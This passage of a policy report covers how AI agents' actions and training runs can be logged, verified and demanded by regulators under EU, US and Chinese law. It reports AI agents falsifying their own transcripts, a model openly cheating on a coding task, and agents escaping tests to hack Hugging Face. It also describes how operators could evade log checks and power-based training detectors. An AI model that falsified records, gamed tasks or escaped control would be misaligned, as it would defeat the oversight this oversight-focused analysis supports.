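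Those models date from early 2025, and the rates may be different now. But OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its much newer GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor, so there is little reason to assume that the problem has gone away. Written reasoning is still worth logging. In 2025 OpenAI researchers found that a model in training sometimes wrote openly that it would cheat on a coding task, and then did so. An investigator could treat reasoning somewhat like testimony, giving an admission more weight than an innocent explanation. An agent with access to its own files might also falsify its transcript, which is a reason to store the log where the agent can't access it.

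The deployer may not have the full reasoning either, because some developers show their customers only a summary. The housing association would then have to ask the developer for the agent's full reasoning about the plumber's email before the developer deleted that reasoning.

### Open-weight models on private machines

All of these methods work only if someone has kept a log. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who runs an open-weight model on a home computer to write threatening letters to a neighbour has no duty under the Act to record anything. Such a duty would do little good anyway, because people who run the software themselves can switch off the logging.

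A company that uses an open-weight model to screen job applicants is a deployer like any other and will have to keep logs. But the model's developer has no second copy of the requests, so an investigator who suspects that the company has deleted an entry has nothing to compare its log with.

A private user's agent still leaves traces wherever it deals with someone else. The email provider records the threatening emails it delivers, and a bank records transfers. If the user rents computing power, the cloud host knows who paid and how long the rental lasted, though usually not what the model wrote. Chan and colleagues suggest that services could admit agents without an ID but limit how many requests they make. That would slow a spam campaign, but not a fraudster who needs only one transfer. Banks could reasonably be stricter, since they already have to know who their customers are.

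Requiring everyone to log private use would do much more harm than the missing logs do. It would mean installing monitoring software on home computers, and criminals could avoid it by running a copy of the model without that software. Supervisors are better off accepting that some uses will leave no log and concentrating on the points where an agent's actions reach other people.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

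Logs can compromise the privacy of the people recorded in them. The most prominent dispute over this so far arose from a copyright suit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles to train AI models. The newspaper wanted to know how often ChatGPT had reproduced its work. OpenAI normally deleted users' content after 30 days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts retaining all ChatGPT user data including deleted chats*.

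On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Her order, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. In its objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), OpenAI called the order "sweeping, unprecedented" and argued that it threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users and that no evidence justified it. A more senior judge upheld the order in June.

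Gülen (2025), in *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats*, reports that the order did not cover OpenAI's large business and education customers, or software firms whose contracts required OpenAI to keep none of their data. It did cover ordinary subscribers, so a person who had told ChatGPT about an illness and then deleted the conversation could not make OpenAI erase it.

OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York approved the terms, which the two sides had agreed, in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). But in October The New York Times was still demanding that OpenAI keep a set of data from April to September, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). OpenAI no longer had to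 keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain.

The parties also fought over how many conversations the newspaper's lawyers could see. The Times first asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million, which it said would take about 12 weeks to anonymise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025). OpenAI later resisted handing over even those 20 million, arguing that 99.99 percent were unrelated to the case. Wang rejected its arguments and found the anonymised records relevant and the privacy safeguards adequate, eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports.

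Both sides had a point. If OpenAI's figure was right, only about 2,000 conversations in the sample were relevant, and finding them meant letting strangers hold millions of irrelevant ones. But users who had tried to get around the newspaper's paywall could have erased the evidence by deleting their conversations. The case also matters for logging rules, because once a firm stores conversations for a supervisor, lawyers in unrelated lawsuits may demand them too. A law that requires logs should therefore specify who else may use them.

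### Keeping logs without exposing people

**Short retention** is the simplest protection, because nobody can leak or demand a log that no longer exists. It suits casual chats, which the AI Act does not require anyone to keep for six months unless they form part of a high-risk system. It works badly for decisions about people's jobs, loans or benefits, where harm may take months to emerge. A firm could compromise by deleting the text of conversations early and keeping the times, versions and actions for longer, though in the nurse's case that would delete the bank statements an investigator needs.

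**Pseudonyms** replace names with codes, and someone else keeps the list that connects the two. But people often identify themselves in what they write. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of their names. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified one of them, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from searches about her town and people who shared her surname. A conversation with a chatbot usually reveals much more than a search. Pseudonyms still help against casual snooping by employees, but they don't make conversations safe to publish.

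**Sealed storage** means encrypting the logs so the firm's ordinary staff cannot read them. The firm might hold one part of the key and an independent trustee the other, so neither could open a file alone. This protects the logs from curious employees and many hackers. But it also stops the firm from checking the logs for problems, which deployers of high-risk systems have a duty to do. A sensible arrangement would leave logs open to a small monitoring team for the first month, say, and then seal them.

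**Access by warrant** adds an independent decision about when sealed logs may be opened. The AI Act has a similar rule for police who use AI to search recorded footage for a particular suspect's face. In most cases they must ask a judge, or an authority whose decisions a court can review, for permission in advance or within 48 hours. If refused, they must stop and delete the data. The same kind of rule could apply to anyone who wants to read an identified person's conversations without that person's consent.

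Requiring a warrant for every file would rule out routine examination without suspicion. The law could instead divide the records by how much they reveal. Supervisors would see versions, settings, actions and pseudonymous samples whenever they asked, but would need consent or a warrant to read a named person's text. The nurse would presumably consent. The supervisor could find the other parents the bank wrongly refused by searching the pseudonymous log for applications that included benefit payments but showed an income of zero, and could then order the bank to look up their names and write to them.

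## Keeping records complete and hard to falsify

Anyone who relies on a log needs to know whether someone altered it later, whether it was true when written, and whether anything is missing. Suppose the clerk at the housing association denies approving the £8,400 payment that went to a fraudster, although the log shows her approval. An employee may have added the approval afterwards, which locking the file would have prevented. Locking it would not have helped if the agent's software recorded a false approval at the time, or if the clerk cancelled the payment seconds later and the log omits the cancellation.

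### Detecting later changes

Write-once storage does not let users overwrite or delete a file before a set date. Brokers can use it to comply with SEC Rule 17a-4, and large cloud hosts offer it as a setting. It works well against an employee trying to hide a mistake. But a firm that runs its own storage could put a doctored copy on a new device and present it as the original.

Other methods make changes visible instead of preventing them. They rely on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing a single letter gives a different one. In a **hash chain**, the computer calculates each entry's hash from that entry and the previous entry's hash.

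The table uses a toy rule that anyone can check by hand: multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the payment in pounds and keep the last three digits. The chain starts from 000.

| Payment | Calculation | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes £8,400 to £840 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £120 | 000 × 7 + 120 = 120 | 120 | 120 |
| £8,400 | 120 × 7 + 8,400 = 9,240 | 240 | 680 |
| £75 | 240 × 7 + 75 = 1,755 | 755 | 835 |

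The £75 payment is the same in both versions, but its fingerprint differs, so anyone who kept the number 755 can tell that the log has changed. The toy rule is too weak for real use because it would miss a change from £8,400 to £9,400. Real systems use formulas such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to create two files with the same fingerprint.

Checking one old entry against the latest fingerprint in a chain means recalculating every fingerprint from that entry onward. A **Merkle tree** is quicker to check. The computer fingerprints each entry, joins the fingerprints in pairs and fingerprints each pair, then repeats this until one fingerprint, the root, is left. Each round halves the number of fingerprints, so a million entries take about 20 rounds. To prove that an entry belongs to the tree, a firm gives the supervisor the entry and one neighbouring fingerprint from each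 round. For a million entries, these fingerprints take up about 640 bytes, at 32 bytes each. The supervisor uses them to recalculate the root and compares it with the one on file.

This would let the bank prove that its record of the nurse's refusal is the original, without revealing any other applicant. According to *Right to History* (2026), similar trees already protect billions of certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites.

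Firms can also delete personal data without breaking a chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design in which the chain covers a fingerprint of each text rather than the text itself, so a firm can erase the text when the retention period ends and still prove what the system decided.

### Lodging the latest fingerprint with an outsider

Whoever controls a hash chain can rewrite it. A dishonest manager could change the £8,400 to £840, recalculate the later fingerprints and present a consistent log whose final fingerprint is 835. Only an outsider who had already received the original fingerprint, 755, would notice. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that when a firm keeps a tamper-evident log within its own systems, everyone else still has to trust the firm.

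Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested several protections on a simulated log of 10,000 agent actions. A hash chain alone exposed edits at nine of ten positions but missed an edit to the final entry, because there was no later fingerprint to check it against. It also missed all ten forks, in which an operator keeps two internally consistent versions of events and shows them to different people. They caught every change when they also built Merkle trees and posted the roots on a public blockchain, a database that many computers hold jointly. Each action took about 48 microseconds to record and 512 bytes to store.

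They estimated that recording the roots for 100,000 actions would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, a large blockchain, or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. A firm can instead send its latest fingerprint straight to the supervisor, so supervision doesn't need a blockchain. One fingerprint an hour comes to about 280 kilobytes a year and reveals nothing about the log's contents. A second recipient, such as a commercial timestamping service, would protect the firm if the supervisor lost or altered its copy.

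With hourly fingerprints, a firm could still rewrite up to an hour of entries before outsiders held a fingerprint of them. A fingerprint also cannot restore a lost log. It would only prove that the log had existed, so the law would have to penalise the loss itself.

### Checking that entries were true when written

A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with the software that runs an agent and passes messages between the model and its tools. They made the software omit the model's reply from the record in 14 runs and add a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. All 28 records passed the hash chain's integrity check.

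AI agents can also falsify records. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an outside evaluator, studied their behaviour, and its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts.

Careful reading is a poor defence against falsified records. When Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 records, human readers working in groups of three spotted 37 percent of the changes. One AI model flagged 85 percent of the altered records, but also 42 percent of the unaltered ones.

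A second record, made outside the agent's software, worked much better. The researchers logged what passed between the software and the model, and which programs ran on the computer. Comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The researchers had set the comparison rules before the records existed. The runs were coding tasks in a controlled setting, so the method might work less well in a busy company, though a similar comparison could have exposed Madoff's fraud.

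The second record should come from someone the first record-keeper doesn't control. For the housing association, the bank can confirm the payment, and the model's developer may have its own record of the agent's requests. None of the 16 agent frameworks Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework, so deployers would have to arrange for such a record separately.

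Approvals need the same treatment, because the agent itself often records them. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends that a separate authorisation system record the person's permission before the agent acts, including key details such as an email's recipient and attachment. For a payment, the record would include the account number, so the bank could refuse a transfer to any other account. Even so, the record would not prove that the person understood what they were approving.

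**Hardware attestation** checks that the recording software is the version the supervisor approved. As the machine starts, a secure chip computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a built-in secret key. The supervisor checks the signature with the chip maker's public key and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version. If an engineer had removed the code that logs payments, the fingerprints would not match.

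Attestation doesn't show whether the information reaching the software is true. If a fraudster passed off their bank details as a plumber's, an attested recorder would log them as the plumber's. Attestation also depends on the chip maker's honesty and competence. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) notes that owners with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, although most such attacks leave damage that an inspector could find.

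### Finding what is missing

Records can be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, accepts only one tool request per reply. If the model sends several, the program rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that, for this or one other reason, replies were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model, although the records looked complete.

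Zhao illustrates the problem with a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log is signed and intact and lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. People also use that account, so the gateway would have to record which program sent the fourth email to show whether it came from the agent. A single unapproved email from the agent would disprove the firm's claim. To prove the claim, the firm would need a complete record from a gateway that no email can bypass, and a matching approval for each email the agent sent.

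For training, the supply of computing can play the gateway's part, because a hidden run leaves chip time unexplained. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40 percent of capacity for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

The developer's declared training runs total 2.2 × 10^25 operations. The developer still has to explain the remaining 9 × 10^24, which is close to the EU's 10^25 threshold for systemic risk.

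The gap may have an innocent explanation. The developer may have used the chips to serve customers, run small experiments or attempt training runs that failed, all of which should appear in other records. Chips also often repeat calculations during training because storing the results would take too much memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared as 10^25 operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. If the 40 percent includes repeated calculations and the declared figure doesn't, a repeat rate of about 41 percent would account for the whole gap.

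The estimate of chip use matters just as much. At 28 percent of capacity there would be no gap, while at 50 percent it would nearly double. According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, chips can run at anything from below 1 percent to around 90 percent of capacity, and no simple measurement reveals the figure. They suggest three ways around this:

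- Count the hours in which chips were active, and assume that the declared work ran about as efficiently as possible. An honest developer with inefficient software may then seem to have hours missing.
- Estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips used. The relationship varies with the chip, the temperature and the type of work.
- Check whether the pattern of electricity use over time matches the declared work.

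A dishonest developer could also close the gap by inflating its declarations. It could declare the same run twice, or submit code padded with calculations that its chips never performed. Baker and colleagues think supervisors could find duplicates fairly easily but would have more trouble detecting padded code.

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that electricity measurements can help. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a detector that learned the normal current of a GPU, the type of chip most AI runs on, while it was idle or answering requests. The detector then caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among those requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a supervisor monitoring 10,000 chips with a sensor each would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so it would have to look for patterns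 across many chips. The detector can also miss training without any sign of failure if the operator secretly trains a model while the detector is learning the normal current.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training with one power meter for a whole data centre. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. An operator could hide training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations by greatly varying the work in each training step, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs. In small-scale experiments, this disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computing to train an equally good model. A meter could therefore deter cheating even if it missed some runs. But the method is meant for sites where the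 operator has declared that it only serves requests, so it would be less useful where some training is permitted.

These checks cover only chips the supervisor knows about. Finding secret data centres is mainly a problem for treaty verification, but a national supervisor can at least compare a developer's declared chips with its purchase records.

### Checking how a developer trained a model

Even if the declared computing matched the available computing exactly, the supervisor would not know what data the developer used. It could repeat the whole training run, but that would cost as much as the original and require the developer to hand over its data and methods. Researchers have been looking for cheaper and more private checks.

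In Shavit's 2023 scheme, chips would save fingerprints of the weights in their memory at random moments, and the developer would keep the data, settings and checkpoints from each training run. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips and ask the developer to show which run had produced each fingerprint. To protect trade secrets, the two sides could check the files on computers they both trusted.

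Inspectors could check a small sample of chips. Shavit's example assumes a developer with 100,000 chips and one fingerprint per chip every ten days. Inspecting about 770 chips a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching, within a month of its end, a training run that exceeded a legal limit by 10^25 operations. If the excess were 13 times larger, 60 chips would be enough. But the scheme needs special software on the chips, and Shavit had no reliable way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

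Inspectors also need to know that the developer's training files are genuine. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) found that a model does unusually well on examples it has just seen, and that this effect fades as training continues. A checkpoint should therefore show the strongest memory of the data the developer says came immediately before it. In the paper's method, a fingerprint of the whole dataset also determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one example would change both, so a developer could not easily invent a different dataset that led to the same model.

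These tests used about 1.3 percent as much computing as the original training, although inspectors would also have to repeat any suspicious stretches of training. The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The method can miss small additions of data, even ones as harmful as the insecure code in the GPT-4o experiment. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of the data as it learns, so it would have missed the office assistant's faulty reward. Inspectors also have to see the data and weights, although Choi and colleagues suggest that a jointly trusted cluster could limit the exposure.

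*OVIG* (2026) proposed having other machines repeat selected stretches of training from saved checkpoints. Different chips can give slightly different results even when everyone is honest, so the check has to allow for small discrepancies. A developer might be able to hide a minor change within that margin.

A **zero-knowledge proof** would avoid both the tolerance and the disclosure. It proves mathematically that a computer carried out a specified calculation correctly, without revealing the private data. Anyone can check the proof quickly, but producing it is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times longer than the step itself. At that rate, a run of 1,000 steps would take roughly one and a half to three days to prove.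 Pre-training a frontier model involves a far larger model and many more steps.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by proving a test result rather than the training. The developer first commits to a particular model by handing over a kind of fingerprint of it. The auditor chooses the test questions only after that, so the developer can't prepare the model for them. The developer then runs the test and proves the score without revealing the weights. The main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof doesn't show how the developer trained the model, or whether customers are using the same one.

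Proofs that an answer came from a particular model may become practical first. Xia and colleagues cite a company, Attestable, that reports proving the output of a model with 31 billion weights at 53 tokens (word fragments) per second on one GPU. A customer could use such a proof to detect that a developer had safety-tested one model and then substituted another.

### Running audits in sealed hardware

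An auditor may want to keep its test questions secret so that developers can't train for them, while the developer wants to keep its weights secret. Sealed hardware can protect both by creating an area inside a computer with encrypted memory that even the computer's owner can't normally read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built and tested such a system in *Attestable Audits* (2025). Each side first uses attestation to check what software is running in the protected area. The developer then sends in the encrypted model and the auditor sends in the encrypted test. The hardware runs the test and publishes only the score, with a signed statement linking it to fingerprints of the model and the questions. Customers can later check that they are using the model that received the score.

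The prototype was slow because its sealed area could use only an ordinary processor, not a GPU. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights at 1.84 tokens a second, while the uncompressed model ran at 202 on a GPU. A test producing a million tokens would take more than six days instead of about 80 minutes. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Compression and other limits also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 58.9 to 51.4 percent, so the audit results partly reflected the effects of the sealing.

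Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in sealing could reduce the extra cost to about five times. In 2025, however, such sealing did not extend across several GPUs, and the largest models need more than one. Everyone also has to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack sealed areas. Running the same audit on hardware from several makers would make a false score less likely but a leak more likely, because a thief would need to break into only one maker's hardware.

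### What supervisors could require now

Hash chains, and fingerprints of the logs stored outside the firm, are cheap and mature enough to require of any firm that already has to keep logs. For payments, emails and other important actions, a supervisor could also require firms to compare their logs regularly with a record that the agent's software doesn't write. Small deployers could rely on their bank or email provider for that record.

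Frontier developers could start reporting their chip hours alongside their declared training runs. A supervisor could use the estimates to decide where to ask questions, but they are too rough for an unexplained gap to prove wrongdoing. Sealed audits are ready for trials on smaller models. Proofs of a whole frontier training run and chips that log their own weights still need years of work, or at least much more efficient methods than those published so far.

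Baker and colleagues similarly conclude that, until research advances substantially, determined states could probably get around checks based on chips and sensors. They point out that interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people, and an engineer who worked on an undeclared run would know that it was missing from the records.

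## The legal powers to demand records

A supervisor can run such checks only if the law entitles it to see the records. The EU now has detailed powers to demand them. American states mostly receive summaries, so officials who want more have turned to subpoenas. China makes firms register many public AI services and open them to inspection.

### From a question to a fine in the EU

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, began enforcing the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. The Commission can start by questioning a developer and, if the answers are unsatisfactory, go as far as taking the model off the market.

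**Requests for information** come under Article 91. The Commission may ask a developer for the technical documentation it must already keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to judge whether the developer is obeying the Act. It does not have to wait for an incident. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, each request must state its purpose, legal basis and deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for anything they leave out.

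**Evaluations** come under Article 92. The AI Office may test a model, after consulting a board of national representatives, if the documents are not enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, an alert from a panel of independent scientists can prompt a test, and the Commission may appoint outside experts to carry it out.

Article 92 names only one form of inside access, source code. Under the detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may also ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Before appointing an expert, it must consider the expert's ties to developers, including any contracts in at least the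 previous 12 months.

The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators did. This keeps the test questions secret, but it also removes the only record of the evaluators' conduct held outside the Commission, and the regulation does not require the Commission to keep its own. If the Commission kept a tamper-evident log, a court could later check whether the evaluators had looked at things they had no reason to see.

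Article 93 lets the Commission order **corrective measures**. It can require a developer to meet its legal duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can avoid such an order by offering commitments, which the Commission may then make binding. In an emergency, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings, for example by temporarily keeping a model off the market if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage to health or safety.

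Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to a developer that refuses access or gives misleading answers.

Before fining a developer, the Commission must give it at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings. The developer can see the documents behind those findings, with other firms' business secrets removed. The Commission normally has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each formal request restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. The code of practice requires its signatories to keep their documentation for roughly that long.

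None of these articles mentions searching offices or questioning staff, both of which the Commission can do in competition cases. If a manager overruled a worried tester in conversation and nobody wrote it down, the Commission would probably learn of it only from an insider. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

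### What national authorities can see

National authorities, rather than the AI Office, supervise most of the systems that firms build on these models. Orrick (2024), a law firm, explains that these authorities use the powers in the EU's general law on product safety checks, which include unannounced inspections. Article 74 also requires the supplier of a high-risk system to give the authority full access to the system's documentation and the data used to train and test it. The authority can see the source code only if the documents and tests have proved insufficient and it needs the code to judge whether the system complies.

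This order suits the case of the nurse whose bank refused her a car loan. The authority in that case would normally be the country's financial supervisor, which would want the April test report and the edited instructions but would probably never need the code.

The national supervisor might also need information about the underlying model, which belongs to another company. According to the European Commission's *Article 75* page, a supervisor that can't get this information itself can send a reasoned request to the AI Office. The AI Office must then supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days, so the supervisor depends on the office's judgment of what matters in a lending case. The supervisor will also have little use for these powers before December 2027, when the postponed duties for lending systems begin.

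### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Until then, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, had found the office's approach "very cooperative". Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and fine the company if it ignores that too.

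OpenAI and Anthropic soon received more pointed questions, because agents from both companies had broken out of tests over the summer and hacked outside organisations. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

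In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Whether the EU's research exemption covers a test that escapes

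The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. MLex (2026) notes that this exemption does not cover tests in the real world, but that it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes from a closed test and attacks real systems.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the attack on Hugging Face probably falls outside the Act's reporting duty, because that duty covers models on the market and the model that escaped was unreleased. But OpenAI had said that more than one model was involved. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade body for small technology firms, points out in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe. Stanciuc reports a third view, from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal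 research.

The trade body's argument seems right for GPT-5.6 Sol, because that model had already been released when it was tested. The unreleased model is a harder case. The test had real-world effects, but OpenAI did not intend its agents to leave the test, and the Act defines real-world testing as something a firm does on purpose to gather data about how a system performs in its intended use.

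If the courts accept that argument, the exemption will protect developers during some of their riskiest work, because they often test systems for dangerous abilities before release and with safeguards switched off. Lawmakers could keep the exemption for tests that stay contained and end it once a system reaches someone else's computers.

### What American states receive

Under California's SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

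New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows only 72 hours. Its penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Until then, none of the three laws requires anyone outside a company to check its practices routinely.

Otherwise, state officials get much less information than their European counterparts. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* notes that even when an incident is reportable, these laws require little more than a summary. California's emergency office also receives summaries of the risks from internal use, but SB 53 gives it no express power to inspect the records behind them or test a model. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on SB 53, concludes that California still has to ensure that the government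 receives enough information about serious incidents.

Congress has not passed a comparable law, though members have proposed bills such as the FRONTIER Act. Instead, OpenAI and other developers agreed with the White House in autumn 2026 to strengthen internal oversight and accept independent audits. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes this framework as nonbinding. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said developers would have to make the commitments more specific.

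The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can treat a broken public promise as deception, even if the promise was voluntary. It can do so only if the promise is specific enough for a breach to be clear. A pledge to "strengthen oversight" would be very hard to enforce, unlike a pledge to keep every agent's transcript for a year.

### Subpoenas

American officials who want the underlying records usually have to rely on much older powers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September 2026. Duball reports that he then served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, for more details about the security and risks of the company's models. The state sued OpenAI in November.

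The FTC can issue similar demands when it suspects a company of breaking the law. It can also order companies to answer questions for a general study, without accusing them of anything. In September 2025, it used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. Duball reports that a year later, the FTC was expected to step up an investigation of OpenAI and other AI developers.

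American courts give agencies wide scope to demand records. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may require information just to check that a company is obeying the law. The demand must be within the agency's authority, relevant to its inquiry and reasonably definite. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a rule that let police read hotels' guest registers on the spot, because owners who refused risked punishment without first having a chance to have a neutral official review the demand. Congress could therefore probably let an agency supervising AI examine developers' records without suspecting a violation, as long as developers could challenge a demand before facing a penalty.

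A subpoena can reach the emails and private messages that a developer would leave out of a summary. But it can't produce a log the company never kept, or one it deleted before it had any reason to expect an investigation. It also provides evidence about one suspected wrong, not the regular figures that routine supervision needs.

### Registration and inspection in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the national registration for generative AI.

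Under official guidance from 2024, a developer should check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96 percent of them should be free of unlawful or harmful content. The developer should also maintain a bank of at least 2,000 test questions.

Regulators can inspect a service without waiting for an incident. The provider must then explain the source, size and type of its training data, the rules for labeling it and how the algorithm works, and give the inspectors technical help. In principle, regulators can get more detail about the training process than any American state can routinely demand.

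The Cybersecurity Law separately requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. These logs may record when a user connected but not what an agent did. Under a 2025 rule, providers must normally mark AI-generated content. If they supply it without a visible mark at a user's request, they must record who received it and keep that record for at least six months.

Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have had to report larger cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or within one hour if the incident affects critical infrastructure. These deadlines would cover a serious hack by an AI agent, but not a wrongly refused loan. Much of the security assessment concerns political content, so a service that passes it may still have poor records of its decisions about individuals.

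| Law | Who it covers | What they must keep | What officials can demand without an incident | Reporting deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers, with more duties if a model poses systemic risk | Technical documentation, for 10 years under the code | Documents, other information, access to the model | 2 to 15 days under the code | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
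| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Suppliers and deployers | Documentation for 10 years, logs for 6 months | Documents and data; source code as a last resort | 15 days, or less for the gravest incidents | For most breaches, €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Frontier developers, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Material redacted from published documents, for 5 years | Summaries of risks from internal use; yearly audit in Illinois from 2028 | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | $1 million per violation in California; $1 million, then $3 million, in New York |
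| American subpoenas | Most businesses | Nothing until they expect a case | Documents and answers relevant to a lawful inquiry | None | Contempt of court for defying a court order |
| Chinese rules | Public AI services; network operators | Network logs, for 6 months | Explanation of training data and algorithms, technical help | 1 or 4 hours for larger cybersecurity incidents | ¥10 million for the gravest network security failures |

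### An attack that nobody had to report

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four categories in the definition require actual harm. Even the theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result.

The fourth category requires no injury. It covers a model that uses deception against its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

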